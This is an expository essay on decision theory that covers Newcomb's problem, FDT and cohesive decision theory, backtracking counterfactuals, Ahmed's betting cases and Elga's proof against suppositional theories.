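In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post, Schmied suggests regarding advice like FDT's as cooperation with one's past self. Leaving the thousand dollars would then be something like keeping faith with that self, and need not be part of a theory of decision. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this gives up the argument over what "rational" means, which he thought more important than making the advice palatable. Schmied's description seems natural for the hitchhiker, whose past self gave an assurance, but it fits less well when the agent's past self had never heard of the boxes.

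### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz describes how someone might get from binding to theories that tell unbound agents to act as if bound. If it is good to have bound oneself to one-boxing, perhaps a person should deliberately act like someone so bound, and in general choose whatever acts successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz places FDT, cohesive decision theory and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory in this family. An agent who follows Fisher's theory evaluates dispositions and need not have committed herself earlier.

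He objects to the claim that FDT's followers generally do better than followers of CDT or EDT, because which agents do better depends on the problems they meet. His counterexample is Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem.

FDT's defenders might complain that the case is unfair. He answers that the original problem is no fairer, because its predictor in effect gives a million dollars to anyone she believes is a one-boxer, and the demon does the same for two-boxers.

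The Revenge differs from the original, though, because its prize depends on what the agent would do in a different problem from the one she is facing, so no policy for the Revenge itself can win it. Someone could reasonably hold that a problem is fair only if the prize depends on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This reply would suit a theory that evaluates one policy at a time. It is less useful to a cohesive agent, who ranks strategies for all her decisions together and so has to count what she would lose in other problems by one-boxing.

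If she takes into account the possibility of facing the Revenge, she need not one-box in the original. Suppose that the predictor and the demon are each right 99% of the time, and that she takes both boxes if she meets the demon. On average, a strategy of one-boxing in the original then gains her $979,000 if she faces the original and loses her $980,000 if she faces the Revenge. So the evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends one-boxing only if she initially thought the original very slightly more likely than the Revenge. The theory survives the objection, but its advice in the original now depends on how likely she initially thought she was to meet the demon, even though she didn't meet it.

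The reply that such demons are rare therefore matters a great deal to a cohesive agent. Greene supports it by arguing that problems like the hitchhiker's are common. People grant tenure, parole and security clearances partly by predicting what someone will do afterwards, and with a thousand dollars and a million at stake the prediction has to be only slightly better than chance. (If money matters less the more one has, it has to be better than that. Greene cites a calculation by Lewis that puts the threshold at 68%.)

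Schwarz's answer, that real people care about more than money, applies to many of these cases. A parolee who wants to keep his word, or who fears going back to prison, has ordinary reasons to behave well after his release. For him, EDT and CDT already recommend the same behavior as the rival theories.

In one of Greene's examples, a runner who cannot face his usual four laps of the park promises himself that he will stop after three. If he foresees that after three he will judge a fourth worth running, the promise does not persuade him to go, and he gets no exercise. Even though the promise involves nobody else, a runner who dislikes breaking promises to himself has an ordinary reason to stop at three. A runner who cares only about exercise would need another reason, and a rule that favoured the plan he made at home would provide one.

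## Backtracking counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem

Agents who follow CDT take both of Newcomb's boxes because they think the prediction would have been the same whichever choice they made. A one-boxer can try to change their minds by arguing that if they had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that, so the contents of the opaque box would have been different. They could accept this argument without committing themselves, ranking whole plans or giving up CDT. The one-boxer's claim is a backtracking counterfactual, and philosophers disagree about whether such claims are true and whether a person making a choice should rely on them.

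### Jim, Jack and yesterday's quarrel

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) discusses an example he credits to Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

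Both arguments are persuasive, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Lewis explains this by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that people resolve this vagueness differently in different contexts. Under what he calls the standard resolution, we keep the quarrel and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Under the backtracking resolution, we keep his pride and suppose that yesterday went differently.

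Lewis thinks that when someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners adopt the reading that gives the speaker a chance to be right. But they soon return to the usual reading. If we ask whether Jim's pride is harming him, we naturally take the quarrel for granted again and say no, since Jack would refuse him anyway.

Lewis also notices that backtracking conditionals sound better with "would have to". Even many two-boxers find "If I took both boxes, the predictor would have to have foreseen it" natural, but it does not follow that they should take only one box.

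### Why the past stays as it was

In Lewis's theory, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. Similarity can mean many things, so Lewis works out which similarities count from conditionals whose truth we already know.

Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch every missile, that nobody could stop the launch, and that he never pressed the button. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Critics objected that Lewis's theory makes this false, since a world where he presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replies by comparing four worlds where Nixon presses it, assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic:

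| World | How Nixon comes to press the button | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| War | The past matches ours until a few extra neurons fire, against our laws | The missiles launch |
| No miracle | Our laws hold throughout, so the past differs all the way back | Whatever follows from that past |
| Failed signal | As in the war world | A second small miracle stops the signal, but fingerprints and memories remain |
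| Cover-up | As in the war world | A vast miracle stops the signal and removes every trace |

By a miracle Lewis means an event that our laws rule out. It need not break the laws of the world where it happens. If the war world is to be the closest of the four, he argues, the standard resolution must rank differences in this order of importance:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of our laws
2. make the region that matches our world exactly as large as possible
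3. avoid even small, local violations of our laws
4. give little or no weight to approximate similarity

The world where war follows is closer to ours than the world without a miracle because, with one small violation of law, its past matches ours exactly until just before Nixon acts. The world where the signal fails needs another violation and gains only an approximate match with our future, and the world with a cover-up needs widespread miracles. These rules do not themselves favour the past over the future. According to Lewis, the past stays fixed because a small miracle is enough to make two worlds diverge, but making them match again takes an enormous one.

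We can apply the same ranking to a woman who takes both of Newcomb's boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In the closest world where she takes only the opaque box, yesterday is the same and the predictor still expects her to take both, but something in her brain goes differently at the last moment. The opaque box is still empty, so she gets nothing.

Lewis does allow the very recent past to differ. If someone had struck a match that was lying a foot from the matchbox, they would first have had to move it to the box, so there must be a short transition before the supposed event. Yesterday's forecast comes well before any such transition. But a forecast based on brain recordings made less than half a second before the choice might fall within it, and then Lewis's ranking would not clearly hold the forecast fixed.

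Other philosophers doubt that this ranking works. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that, given the physics of irreversible processes, Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases. James Woodward finds it unclear why anyone would use these rules to compare worlds. Causal decision theorists can accept such criticisms, because they need the past to stay fixed but do not need Lewis's explanation of why it does. They face a harder question if the laws are deterministic. As Gallow (2022) points out in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, standard theories then imply that a different choice would have required either a broken law or a different beginning of the universe.

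### The reading that causal decision theory needs

The choice of reading is especially important for Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, which weighs each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result if she performed the act. They call a state causally independent of two acts when it would obtain if she performed one exactly when it would obtain if she performed the other. They treat the million's presence in the box as such a state, so the agent must have the same credence that it would be there whichever act she performed, and taking both boxes comes out better.

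Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that this reasoning fails if the predictor is reliable in a strong sense. Suppose she is right in the actual world and in every nearby world where the agent faces the boxes. Then in the closest worlds where he takes one box she has predicted this, and in the closest worlds where he takes both she has predicted that. Dorst gives the four possible prizes utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101. Gibbard and Harper's formula then yields:

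- One box: 1 × 100 + 0 × 0 = 100
- Both boxes: 0 × 101 + 1 × 10 = 10

On this interpretation, their theory recommends taking one box, as EDT does. Dorst thinks the interpretation is hard to avoid, because any of the nearby worlds might be the agent's own. If the agent believed that the predictor was often wrong in those worlds, he could hardly be confident that she was right in his own.

But worlds can be nearby in different senses. The agent can be almost certain that he is not in a world where he fools the predictor through a last-moment miracle. By Lewis's ranking, such a world may still be the closest one where he acts differently, because its past matches ours exactly. Dorst assumes that the worlds the agent considers possible largely overlap with the ones that matter for counterfactuals, but someone who uses Lewis's ranking should deny this. Gibbard and Harper can therefore keep their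 recommendation, provided they insist on the standard reading.

*Two-boxing is irrational* describes a drawback of this approach. Suppose that the predictor is in fact always right. Before choosing, the agent says "If I were to take one box, she would have predicted it" and "If I were to take both, she would have predicted it." Gibbard and Harper have to count the statement about the act the agent will not perform as false. English speakers would probably not agree.

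Dorst also gives an example without a predictor. Today is a man's only chance to visit the zoo. If he went, it would be true that a year ago he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stayed at home, it would be false. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, last year's state of affairs depends causally on what he does today, which would be backward causation. Lewis avoids this result because he claims only that facts entirely about an earlier time are independent of the present, and being a year away from a visit is partly a fact about the visit. The example shows that Gibbard and Harper's definition is too simple, but it gives no reason to take one box, because the million's being in the box yesterday is a fact entirely about yesterday.

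*Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) explains why choosing seems to call for the standard reading. In the 2015 Super Bowl, Pete Carroll called a pass on his team's last offensive play, the other side intercepted it, and his team lost. He might ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run. But if he wants to make better calls in future, he should hold the situation fixed and ask what a run would have led to.

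This is good advice for a coach, but a one-boxer can accept it. Teams that are ahead often run with the ball to use up time, so calling a run might be a sign of being ahead. But Carroll can see the score, and his call gives him no further evidence about it, so under EDT, too, he should consider only what each play would lead to. Newcomb's agent cannot see what is in the box, so the agent's choice can be evidence about its contents.

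### Horgan's case for one box

Terence Horgan accepted much of Lewis's account and used it to defend one-boxing. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), he argued that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts that call for backtracking. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) traces Horgan's argument through this essay and two later ones.

Horgan's argument depends on what he calls act-independent knowledge, knowledge an agent has without relying on evidence about which act she will choose. An agent who has just heard about the predictor's record may have no idea what she will do, but she already knows that her choice will very probably match the prediction. Two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem, $1,001,000 and $0, require a mismatch. Horgan infers that she may disregard them, which leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

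On the standard reading, the agent keeps the prediction fixed and lets the predictor's success vary. If she is going to take both boxes, she compares the $1,000 she will probably get with the $0 she would get if she took only the opaque box and the predictor was wrong, which she is almost sure will not happen. On the backtracking reading, she keeps the predictor's success fixed and lets the prediction vary, so she compares $1,000 with $1,000,000.

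A causalist will reply that knowing two things will match does not mean that changing one would change the other. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when, and only when, rain is forecast. Before she sees tomorrow's forecast, she can be sure that what she carries will match it, but she cannot get a better forecast by deciding to leave her umbrella at home. A one-boxer may answer that she will have read the forecast before she leaves, whereas the box is still closed when he chooses. His argument then depends on the closed box as well as on knowledge of a match.

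Horgan later doubted that either side could win. He called a 1985 essay *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*, and two arguments in his collected essays, about what the agent has the power to do, show how the sides fail to address each other's reasoning.

The two-boxer restates the dominance argument. Whether the box is full or empty, she can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

The one-boxer argues that she knows she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000, though she doesn't know which. She concludes that she lacks the power to prove the predictor wrong. But she reasons that she does have the power to take one box and the power to take both, so she has the power to get $1,000,000 and the power to get $1,000, and should therefore take one box.

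Each argument seems sound if we accept its sense of "power". The two-boxer considers what she can do given what is in the box, and the one-boxer considers what she can do given that the prediction is right. Someone who rejects the backtracking reading will also reject the one-boxer's sense of "power", so framing the dispute in terms of powers instead of counterfactuals does not reduce the disagreement.

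In a later essay, Horgan drops counterfactuals and relies only on act-independent knowledge. According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan still could not show that one-boxing is the only rational choice. He concluded that maximising expected utility and choosing dominant acts are both part of practical rationality, and that they conflict in Newcomb's problem. The publisher's summary of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes* likewise traces the problem to a conflict between standards built into our ordinary concept of rationality.

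thiagovscoelho thinks that Horgan has understood the problem correctly but that nobody could ever be in it. To know that her act will match the prediction, he argues, the agent must either know both of them or know of some mechanism that links their causes. If the mechanism settles her act whatever she thinks about the boxes, she has no decision to make. If her thinking makes a difference, she cannot know in advance that the prediction will match.

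The last step is doubtful. We can know that two copies of a newspaper have the same headline without having read either. If the predictor has been right about thousands of people who all thought hard about the boxes, her record is evidence that she can predict people whose thinking does make a difference. Someone can therefore have evidence that her prediction matches their choice without knowing what they will choose.

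### Granting the backtracking conditionals

So far, both sides have assumed that if the backtracking conditionals are true, the agent should take one box. John Martin Fischer denied this. *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson 1998) reports his claim that a two-boxer can grant that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently, and still rely on the dominance argument. Carlson considers Fischer's argument ingenious but unsuccessful.

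Fischer's position can seem attractive if we imagine someone who has looked into the opaque box on the agent's behalf and found it empty. He might agree that if she were going to take one box, there would have to have been $1 million in it. But he would still think that she can get only $1,000 or nothing, because the conditional describes a different past that she has no way of getting to.

A two-boxer who accepts the backtracking conditionals has difficulty stating her position, however. Two-boxers usually say that an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one. But on the backtracking reading, the agent would have got $999,000 more by taking one. The two-boxer must therefore either use "would" in two senses or state the dominance argument without it, in terms of what is in the box or what the agent can reach. She then disagrees with Horgan about which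 true conditionals should guide the agent's choice, and no longer about which conditionals are true.

### Disposition, prediction and act

A small causal model shows exactly where the two readings come apart. It has three variables, each with the value 1 for one box and 0 for both. Background conditions *U*, such as the agent's upbringing, determine her disposition *D*. Her disposition determines both the prediction *P* and her act *A*:

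*D* = *U*, *P* = *D*, *A* = *D*

The opaque box is full if *P* is 1 and empty if *P* is 0. For now, the predictor is perfect and nobody acts against their disposition.

Suppose the agent took one box and found the million. To work out what the box would have held if she had taken both, we can use Judea Pearl's three-step method, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) describe in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. We first infer the background conditions from what happened, which gives *U* = 1. We then intervene by replacing the law *A* = *D* with *A* = 0. Finally, we compute the other variables. Her disposition and the prediction are still 1, so the box would still hold the million and she would get $1,001,000.

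Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer a matching account of backtracking, where the laws stay as they are and the background conditions change. With all three laws in force, *A* can be 0 only if *D* is 0, and this requires *U* to be 0. The prediction is then also 0, so the box is empty and she gets $1,000. The results for both kinds of agent are:

| What happened | Supposition | By intervention | By backtracking |
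|---|---|---|---|
| She took one box and got $1,000,000 | She took both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She took both and got $1,000 | She took one | $0 | $1,000,000 |

An intervention resembles Lewis's small miracle, but Lewis needs no miracle when the agent actually does what we are supposing she does, because the closest world is then the actual one. An intervention cuts the arrow from her disposition to her act even then, which affects conditionals inside other conditionals. Suppose again that she took one box and got the million. By intervention, it is true that if she took one box, then if her disposition had been to take both, she would have got nothing, because her act stays fixed at one box while the prediction changes. She did take one box, yet it is false that if her disposition had been to take both, she would have got nothing, because she would have taken both and got $1,000. So an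 inference that almost everyone accepts, from "if A then C" and "A" to "C", fails here. Stern credits this result to Rachel Briggs and proposes a revised theory of counterfactuals to accommodate it. For the simple conditionals in the table, intervening and Lewis's ranking give the same results.

### What else could have been different

The model has only one background condition, so backtracking has a single result. In general, a different act may have several explanations, and we need to say which is most likely. To do this, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a "backtracking conditional", which specifies the probability of each alternative set of background conditions given the actual ones. They pair actual and alternative conditions, discard the pairs that conflict with what happened or with the supposition, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

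For example, suppose half of all people are disposed to take one box, the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and each person has a 1% chance of slipping and acting against her disposition. The predictor therefore predicts 99% of acts correctly. An agent disposed to take one box does so and gets the million. If she had taken both, either she would have had a different disposition and the opaque box would have been empty, or she would have slipped and it would have been full.

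Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a simple backtracking conditional in 2015. Each background condition keeps its actual value with some fixed probability, and otherwise we draw it afresh from its usual distribution. If the fixed probability is one half, the chance of a different disposition is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the chance of a slip is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. She takes both boxes in two ways:

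- Different disposition and no slip: 0.25 × 0.995 = 0.24875
- Same disposition and a slip: 0.75 × 0.005 = 0.00375

The box is therefore empty with probability 0.24875/0.2525, or about 98.5%. But if two-boxing dispositions were as rare as slips, at 1% each, the probability would be only 50%. If only a slip could have been different, the box would certainly be full, just as it is under an intervention.

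So keeping the laws fixed is not enough to support one-boxing. Horgan also needs to claim that if the agent had acted differently, she would have been a different sort of person, rather than the same sort of person acting out of character. That seems right for someone who has thought about the boxes for an hour, but less so for someone who is nearly indifferent between the two choices.

For an agent who has not yet chosen or observed anything, this method gives the same probabilities that EDT uses. Lucas and Kemp's rule leaves the overall distribution of background conditions unchanged. With no observed facts to carry over, the probability that the box would be empty if she took both is therefore her credence that it is empty given that she takes both, which is 99%. If she ranked acts by backtracking counterfactuals, she would make the same choice as someone who follows EDT.

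The two methods differ once she can see into the boxes. Suppose she sees the million. She is then certain that it is there whatever she does, so under EDT she takes both boxes. But people can sensibly say that something they are looking at would have been absent if things had gone differently. In the model, with the fixed probability still at one half, there is about a 97% chance that the box would have been empty if she had taken both. If she ranked her acts by such backtracking conditionals, she would leave the thousand dollars behind, as cohesive decision theory also recommends.

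### What backtracking cannot distinguish

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two causal models always assign the same values to their variables under the same background conditions, then every backtracking counterfactual has the same probability in both. So we cannot use these counterfactuals to tell whether one thing causes another or both have a common cause.

Backtracking conditionals don't distinguish Newcomb's problem from a case where the act causes the box to be filled, which is awkward for one-boxers. Imagine a shop where the assistant watches the customer choose and then puts a million in the box if she takes only that one. Her disposition determines her act, and her act determines whether the money goes in. As in Newcomb's problem, the box is full if she takes one and empty if she takes both. Interventions do distinguish the cases. If she is disposed to take one box and we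 intervene to make her take both, the box is empty in the shop but full in Newcomb's problem.

A causalist thinks this difference is what should matter to someone making a choice. An evidentialist thinks customers in both cases should take one box and sees no harm in using conditionals that treat the two cases alike. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not take sides on Newcomb's problem. They regard backtracking counterfactuals as suited to diagnosis and interventional ones as suited to predicting what an action would change.

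Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, obtain backtracking without a special procedure for changing the background conditions. Like Lewis, they begin with worlds that are closer to or further from the actual one, and they use these to define causation. Their definition is roughly that A causes B if both happened and, for some fact C, B would not have happened if C had still been true but A had not happened.

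In Halpern and Pass's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the closest world where Billy does not throw is one where Suzy does not throw either, the bottle survives there, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. Supposing that Billy does not throw has changed whether Suzy throws, which is not an effect of his throw. To rule this out, Halpern and Pass require C to include the actual background conditions, under which Suzy throws.

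Backtracking can also produce backward causation in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that in the closest world where a one-boxer takes both boxes, she had a different disposition, so the opaque box is empty. By Halpern and Pass's definition, taking one box today then causes the million to have been in the box yesterday. It does not if we hold the background conditions fixed. One-boxers who want to avoid backward causation can still use backtracking conditionals, but they should not define causation with them.

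### An agent who bound herself at eleven

Binding produces conditionals that sound alike but differ in whether they run forward or backward in time. Suppose an agent can bind herself at eleven o'clock to take one box. A perfect predictor makes its forecast at noon, and she receives the boxes at one o'clock. If she does not bind herself, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will foresee this.

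At eleven she says, "If I bind myself, the million will be there." This conditional runs forward in time, from the binding to the forecast and the money, so a causalist and an evidentialist can both rely on it.

She binds herself, and at one o'clock she says, "If I took both boxes, the million would be missing." She is reasoning backwards, from taking both boxes to having left herself free at eleven, in which case the predictor would have left the box empty. On the standard reading her statement is false, because in the closest world where she takes both boxes, she did bind herself, the box is full, and her commitment fails at the last moment.

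In the causal model, her binding takes the place of her disposition, since it determines both the forecast and her act. She actually gets $1,000,000, and the alternatives are:

| Supposition | By intervention | By backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| She had not bound herself at eleven | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She had taken both boxes at one | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The readings give the same result for the first supposition because nothing before the binding in the model could affect the forecast. If a cautious temperament made her likely to bind herself and also made the predictor likely to trust her, the readings could differ there too.

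A causalist can therefore consistently be glad that she bound herself at eleven and wish at one o'clock that the commitment would fail, because the failure would come too late to affect the forecast. She no longer has a choice for that wish to influence. An agent who has only signed a contract that penalises two-boxing still has a choice, so the consequences of taking both boxes matter to her decision.

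An unbound agent who first hears of the boxes at one o'clock may also truly say, on the backtracking reading, that the million would be missing if she took both. But it is too late for her to bind herself before noon, so she needs a separate reason to base her choice on this conditional.

The tense of a conditional can hide whether it backtracks. At one o'clock, an unbound agent who has not looked into the box may also say, "If I bind myself, the million will be there when I open it." The sentence now backtracks, because the predictor put the money in or left it out at noon. It still seems to run forward, as it did at eleven, because she will open the box later. Only an evidentialist would bind herself because of it.

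### When people backtrack

Psychologists have found that people use both readings. As von Kügelgen and colleagues report, Tobias Gerstenberg, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado found in 2013 that people were more likely to backtrack when asked explicitly about the causes of a counterfactual event, but most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

Other experiments suggest that context affects whether people backtrack. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found, also in 2013, that people use the wording, the situation and how deterministic the mechanism is to work out how the supposed event would most likely have come about. Whether they backtrack depends on the explanation they reach. A 2014 study by Jung-Ho Han, William Jimenez-Leal and Steven Sloman suggests that people prefer to backtrack exactly when doing so makes the claim they are considering true. This is close to the charity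 towards speakers that Lewis described.

According to the philosopher Julian Reiss, historians backtrack as a matter of method. When they ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently, they look for earlier conditions that were likely enough at the time and could have led to the change, rather than imagining a miracle.

If Gerstenberg and colleagues' finding carries over to Newcomb's problem, people's answers should depend on which question they are asked. Someone asked how she would have come to take one box may say that she would have been a different sort of person and that the predictor would have noticed. The same person may keep the contents of the box fixed when asked what taking one box would have got her. She can give both answers without changing her mind about anything, and neither answer settles how many boxes she should take.

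Even if everyone backtracked when reasoning about Newcomb's problem, a causalist would not have to take only one box. He could stop using "would" to state his theory and use Lewis's version of CDT, in which the agent considers how things depend causally on what she does. Likewise, an evidentialist can state her theory with conditional credences, so she does not need backtracking conditionals to be good English.

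## Choice when the past and the laws determine the act

A causalist must hold fixed whatever an agent's act cannot affect, even if he avoids the word "would", and under determinism he cannot do this consistently. The woman in the café cannot affect the past or the laws, which together entail that she orders tea. To ask what would have happened if she had ordered coffee, we must therefore let one of them vary.

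Gallow, following the philosopher Cian Dorr, presents the difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims. In the café they are:

1. If she had ordered coffee, nothing would have broken the laws of nature.
2. If she had ordered coffee, the universe would still have begun as it did.
3. If she had ordered coffee, at least one thing that is in fact true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, so would anything that necessarily follows from them.

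Under determinism, the beginning of the universe and the unbroken laws entail every truth, including that she ordered tea. So by the other three claims, everything would have been exactly as it is even if she had ordered coffee, which contradicts claim 3. Lewis gives up claim 1, because the closest world where she orders coffee contains a small miracle. Giving up claim 3 would be worse for CDT, because nothing would then depend on what an agent did, and all her options would have the same expected utility.

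In most decisions, the payoffs don't depend on whether the laws of nature hold, so it does no harm to imagine a world where a small miracle breaks them. Arif Ahmed devised a bet whose payoff does depend on whether they hold.

### A bet on the distant past

In Ahmed's Betting on the Past, which *Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out in detail, Billy makes Suzie choose between two bets on a proposition P:

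| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She is certain that determinism is true, but she does not know which act the past determines.

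P is about the distant past, so CDT tells her to use the same credence *p* in it when she evaluates each bet:

- Bet 1: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $11*p* − $1
- Bet 2: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever *p* is. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and if she follows it, Billy can take a dollar from her every time he repeats the offer.

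Because of the word "actual", P concerns what follows from a world's past under our laws, even when Suzie imagines a world where a small miracle makes her raise her hand. Whether P is true in that world depends only on its past, so a causalist who holds the past fixed must hold P fixed too.

Ahmed also describes the bets another way. If Suzie raised her hand and won $10, then the past and our laws required her to lower it, and something must have broken the laws. The same is true if she lowered her hand and lost $10. So the table could equally well read:

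| | The laws hold | Something breaks the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | She loses $1 | She wins $10 |
| Bet 2 | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

Bet 1 is now a bet at ten to one that the laws will fail in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that they will not.

Ahmed argues that CDT does not let a causalist exclude the two results that cannot happen and leave Suzie a choice between losing a dollar and winning one. Until she decides, she has some credence in P, and the causal formula gives that much weight to her winning $10 by raising her hand. Several of the replies below do exclude these results, but only by changing the theory.

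One could also say that Suzie's act influences the past. On the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended, one thing causes another if the correlation between them would persist if an agent directly controlled the first. By this test, raising her hand makes P false, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed points out that on this theory, if determinism is true, everything anyone does affects all the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation.

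Two-boxers might reply that the bet is Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and that the objection that they will end up poorer is familiar. Ahmed grants that the two problems have a similar structure. But many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor never made mistakes, while everyone he asked about the bets, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. This was not a controlled survey, but notably, the causalists he asked agreed that Suzie should take Bet 2 and denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. Ahmed adds that plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, whereas only someone very odd would believe in an infallible predictor.

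Finally, a causalist could object that an agent whose act is determined has no choice for decision theory to advise her about. Ahmed replies with a case in which the laws are only statistical. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that some proposition Q about the past is true if Suzie lowers her hand and false if she raises it. If she raises her hand, she wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it. But its average return is 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, while the average return from lowering is +$0.20.

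This case seems less damaging to CDT. Suzie might win $3 by raising her hand, just as someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem might find the million. A convinced two-boxer can recommend that she raise her hand without telling her to take a certain loss.

### Elga's two cases

Ahmed's argument uses a causal theory that keeps the past fixed, but changing how the agent supposes an act does not fully solve the problem. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a very large family, which he calls suppositional, can give causalists everything they want. In a suppositional theory, the agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it. This gives her a new set of probabilities in which the act is certain, and she uses them to average the values of the possible outcomes. EDT and the usual versions of CDT are all suppositional.

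In both of Elga's cases, the agent either raises her hand or does not. D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws. Her credence in D is above one half, and she is sure she cannot affect whether D is true.

In Ahmed's *Betting on the laws*, she affirms D by raising her hand and denies D by not raising it. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her. She thinks D is probably true, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

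In *Newcomb on the past*, she cares instead about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. The truth of H is worth *M* to her. Not raising her hand is worth a further *T*, whether or not H is true:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | *M* | 0 |
| She does not | *M* + *T* | *T* |

If *M* is a million and *T* a thousand, these are the prizes in Newcomb's problem, and raising her hand corresponds to taking one box. She cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, so a causalist should say that she ought not to raise her hand.

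To see how the two answers conflict, suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H, and regards them as independent. A theory can keep the past fixed and let the laws give way, or keep the laws fixed and let the past give way:

| | Value of affirming D | Value of denying D | Probability of H if she raises her hand | Probability of H if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
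| Laws fixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Half of D's probability lies in worlds whose past requires her to keep her hand down. If she holds the past fixed and supposes that she raises it, D becomes false in all of these worlds and its probability falls to 0.45. It also falls to 0.45 if she supposes that she does not raise it, so she denies a theory she is 90% sure of. If she holds the laws fixed instead, she affirms D, but supposing that she raises her hand makes H much more likely, so she raises it in the Newcomb case as well. The causalist wants her to affirm D and to keep her hand down in the Newcomb case, and each method gives only one of these answers.

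### The proof

Elga shows that no other suppositional theory does better. The letters below stand for the probabilities the theory assigns when the agent supposes each act:

| | H and D | H and not D | D and not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| She does not | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and D and not-H together entail that she does not. Each row sums to 1.

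In the bet on the laws, affirming D has an expected value of *a*, and denying it has one of *d* + *f*. The theory recommends affirming D only if *a* is greater than *d* + *f*.

In the Newcomb case, raising her hand has an expected value of *M*(*a* + *b*), and not raising it has an expected value of *Md* + *T*. The causalist says she should not raise her hand, which requires *M*(*a* + *b*) to be less than *Md* + *T*, or equivalently *a* + *b* − *d* to be less than *T*/*M*. This must hold however small *T* is compared with *M*, so *a* + *b* − *d* cannot be above zero, and *a* is therefore at most *d* − *b*.

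Together these requirements make *d* + *f* less than *d* − *b*, so *f* + *b* would have to be negative. Probabilities are never negative, so no suppositional theory gives both answers.

The conflict arises in the column where H is true and D is false. The Newcomb case requires H to be at least as probable when she supposes that she keeps her hand down as when she supposes that she raises it. But if H is true and her hand stays down, D is false, so the more firmly she holds H fixed, the more probable it becomes that denying D would be right.

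In a note, Elga also proves that an agent cannot hold both propositions fixed even within one decision. If neither act changed the probability of H or D, then *a* and *e* would both equal her credence in D, and *d* would equal *a* + *b*. The second row would then add up to at least twice her credence in D, which is more than 1.

Elga, a causalist, finds both answers attractive and would also like to keep suppositional theories, but he does not say which to give up. One option is Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is not suppositional and gives both answers, though it faces a proposed counterexample. Adam Bales has some sympathy with another option, that an agent may influence which laws there are if the laws only summarise what happens.

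### Letting the past vary

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ slightly. McNamara retells one of his examples in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, and Nancy, who is debating him, thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have happened and Nancy would have been right. It is absurd to say that a glass of water would have made Frank's career a mistake. Dorr holds that the laws would still have been true and the past would have differed microscopically all the way back, while large-scale history stayed almost the same.

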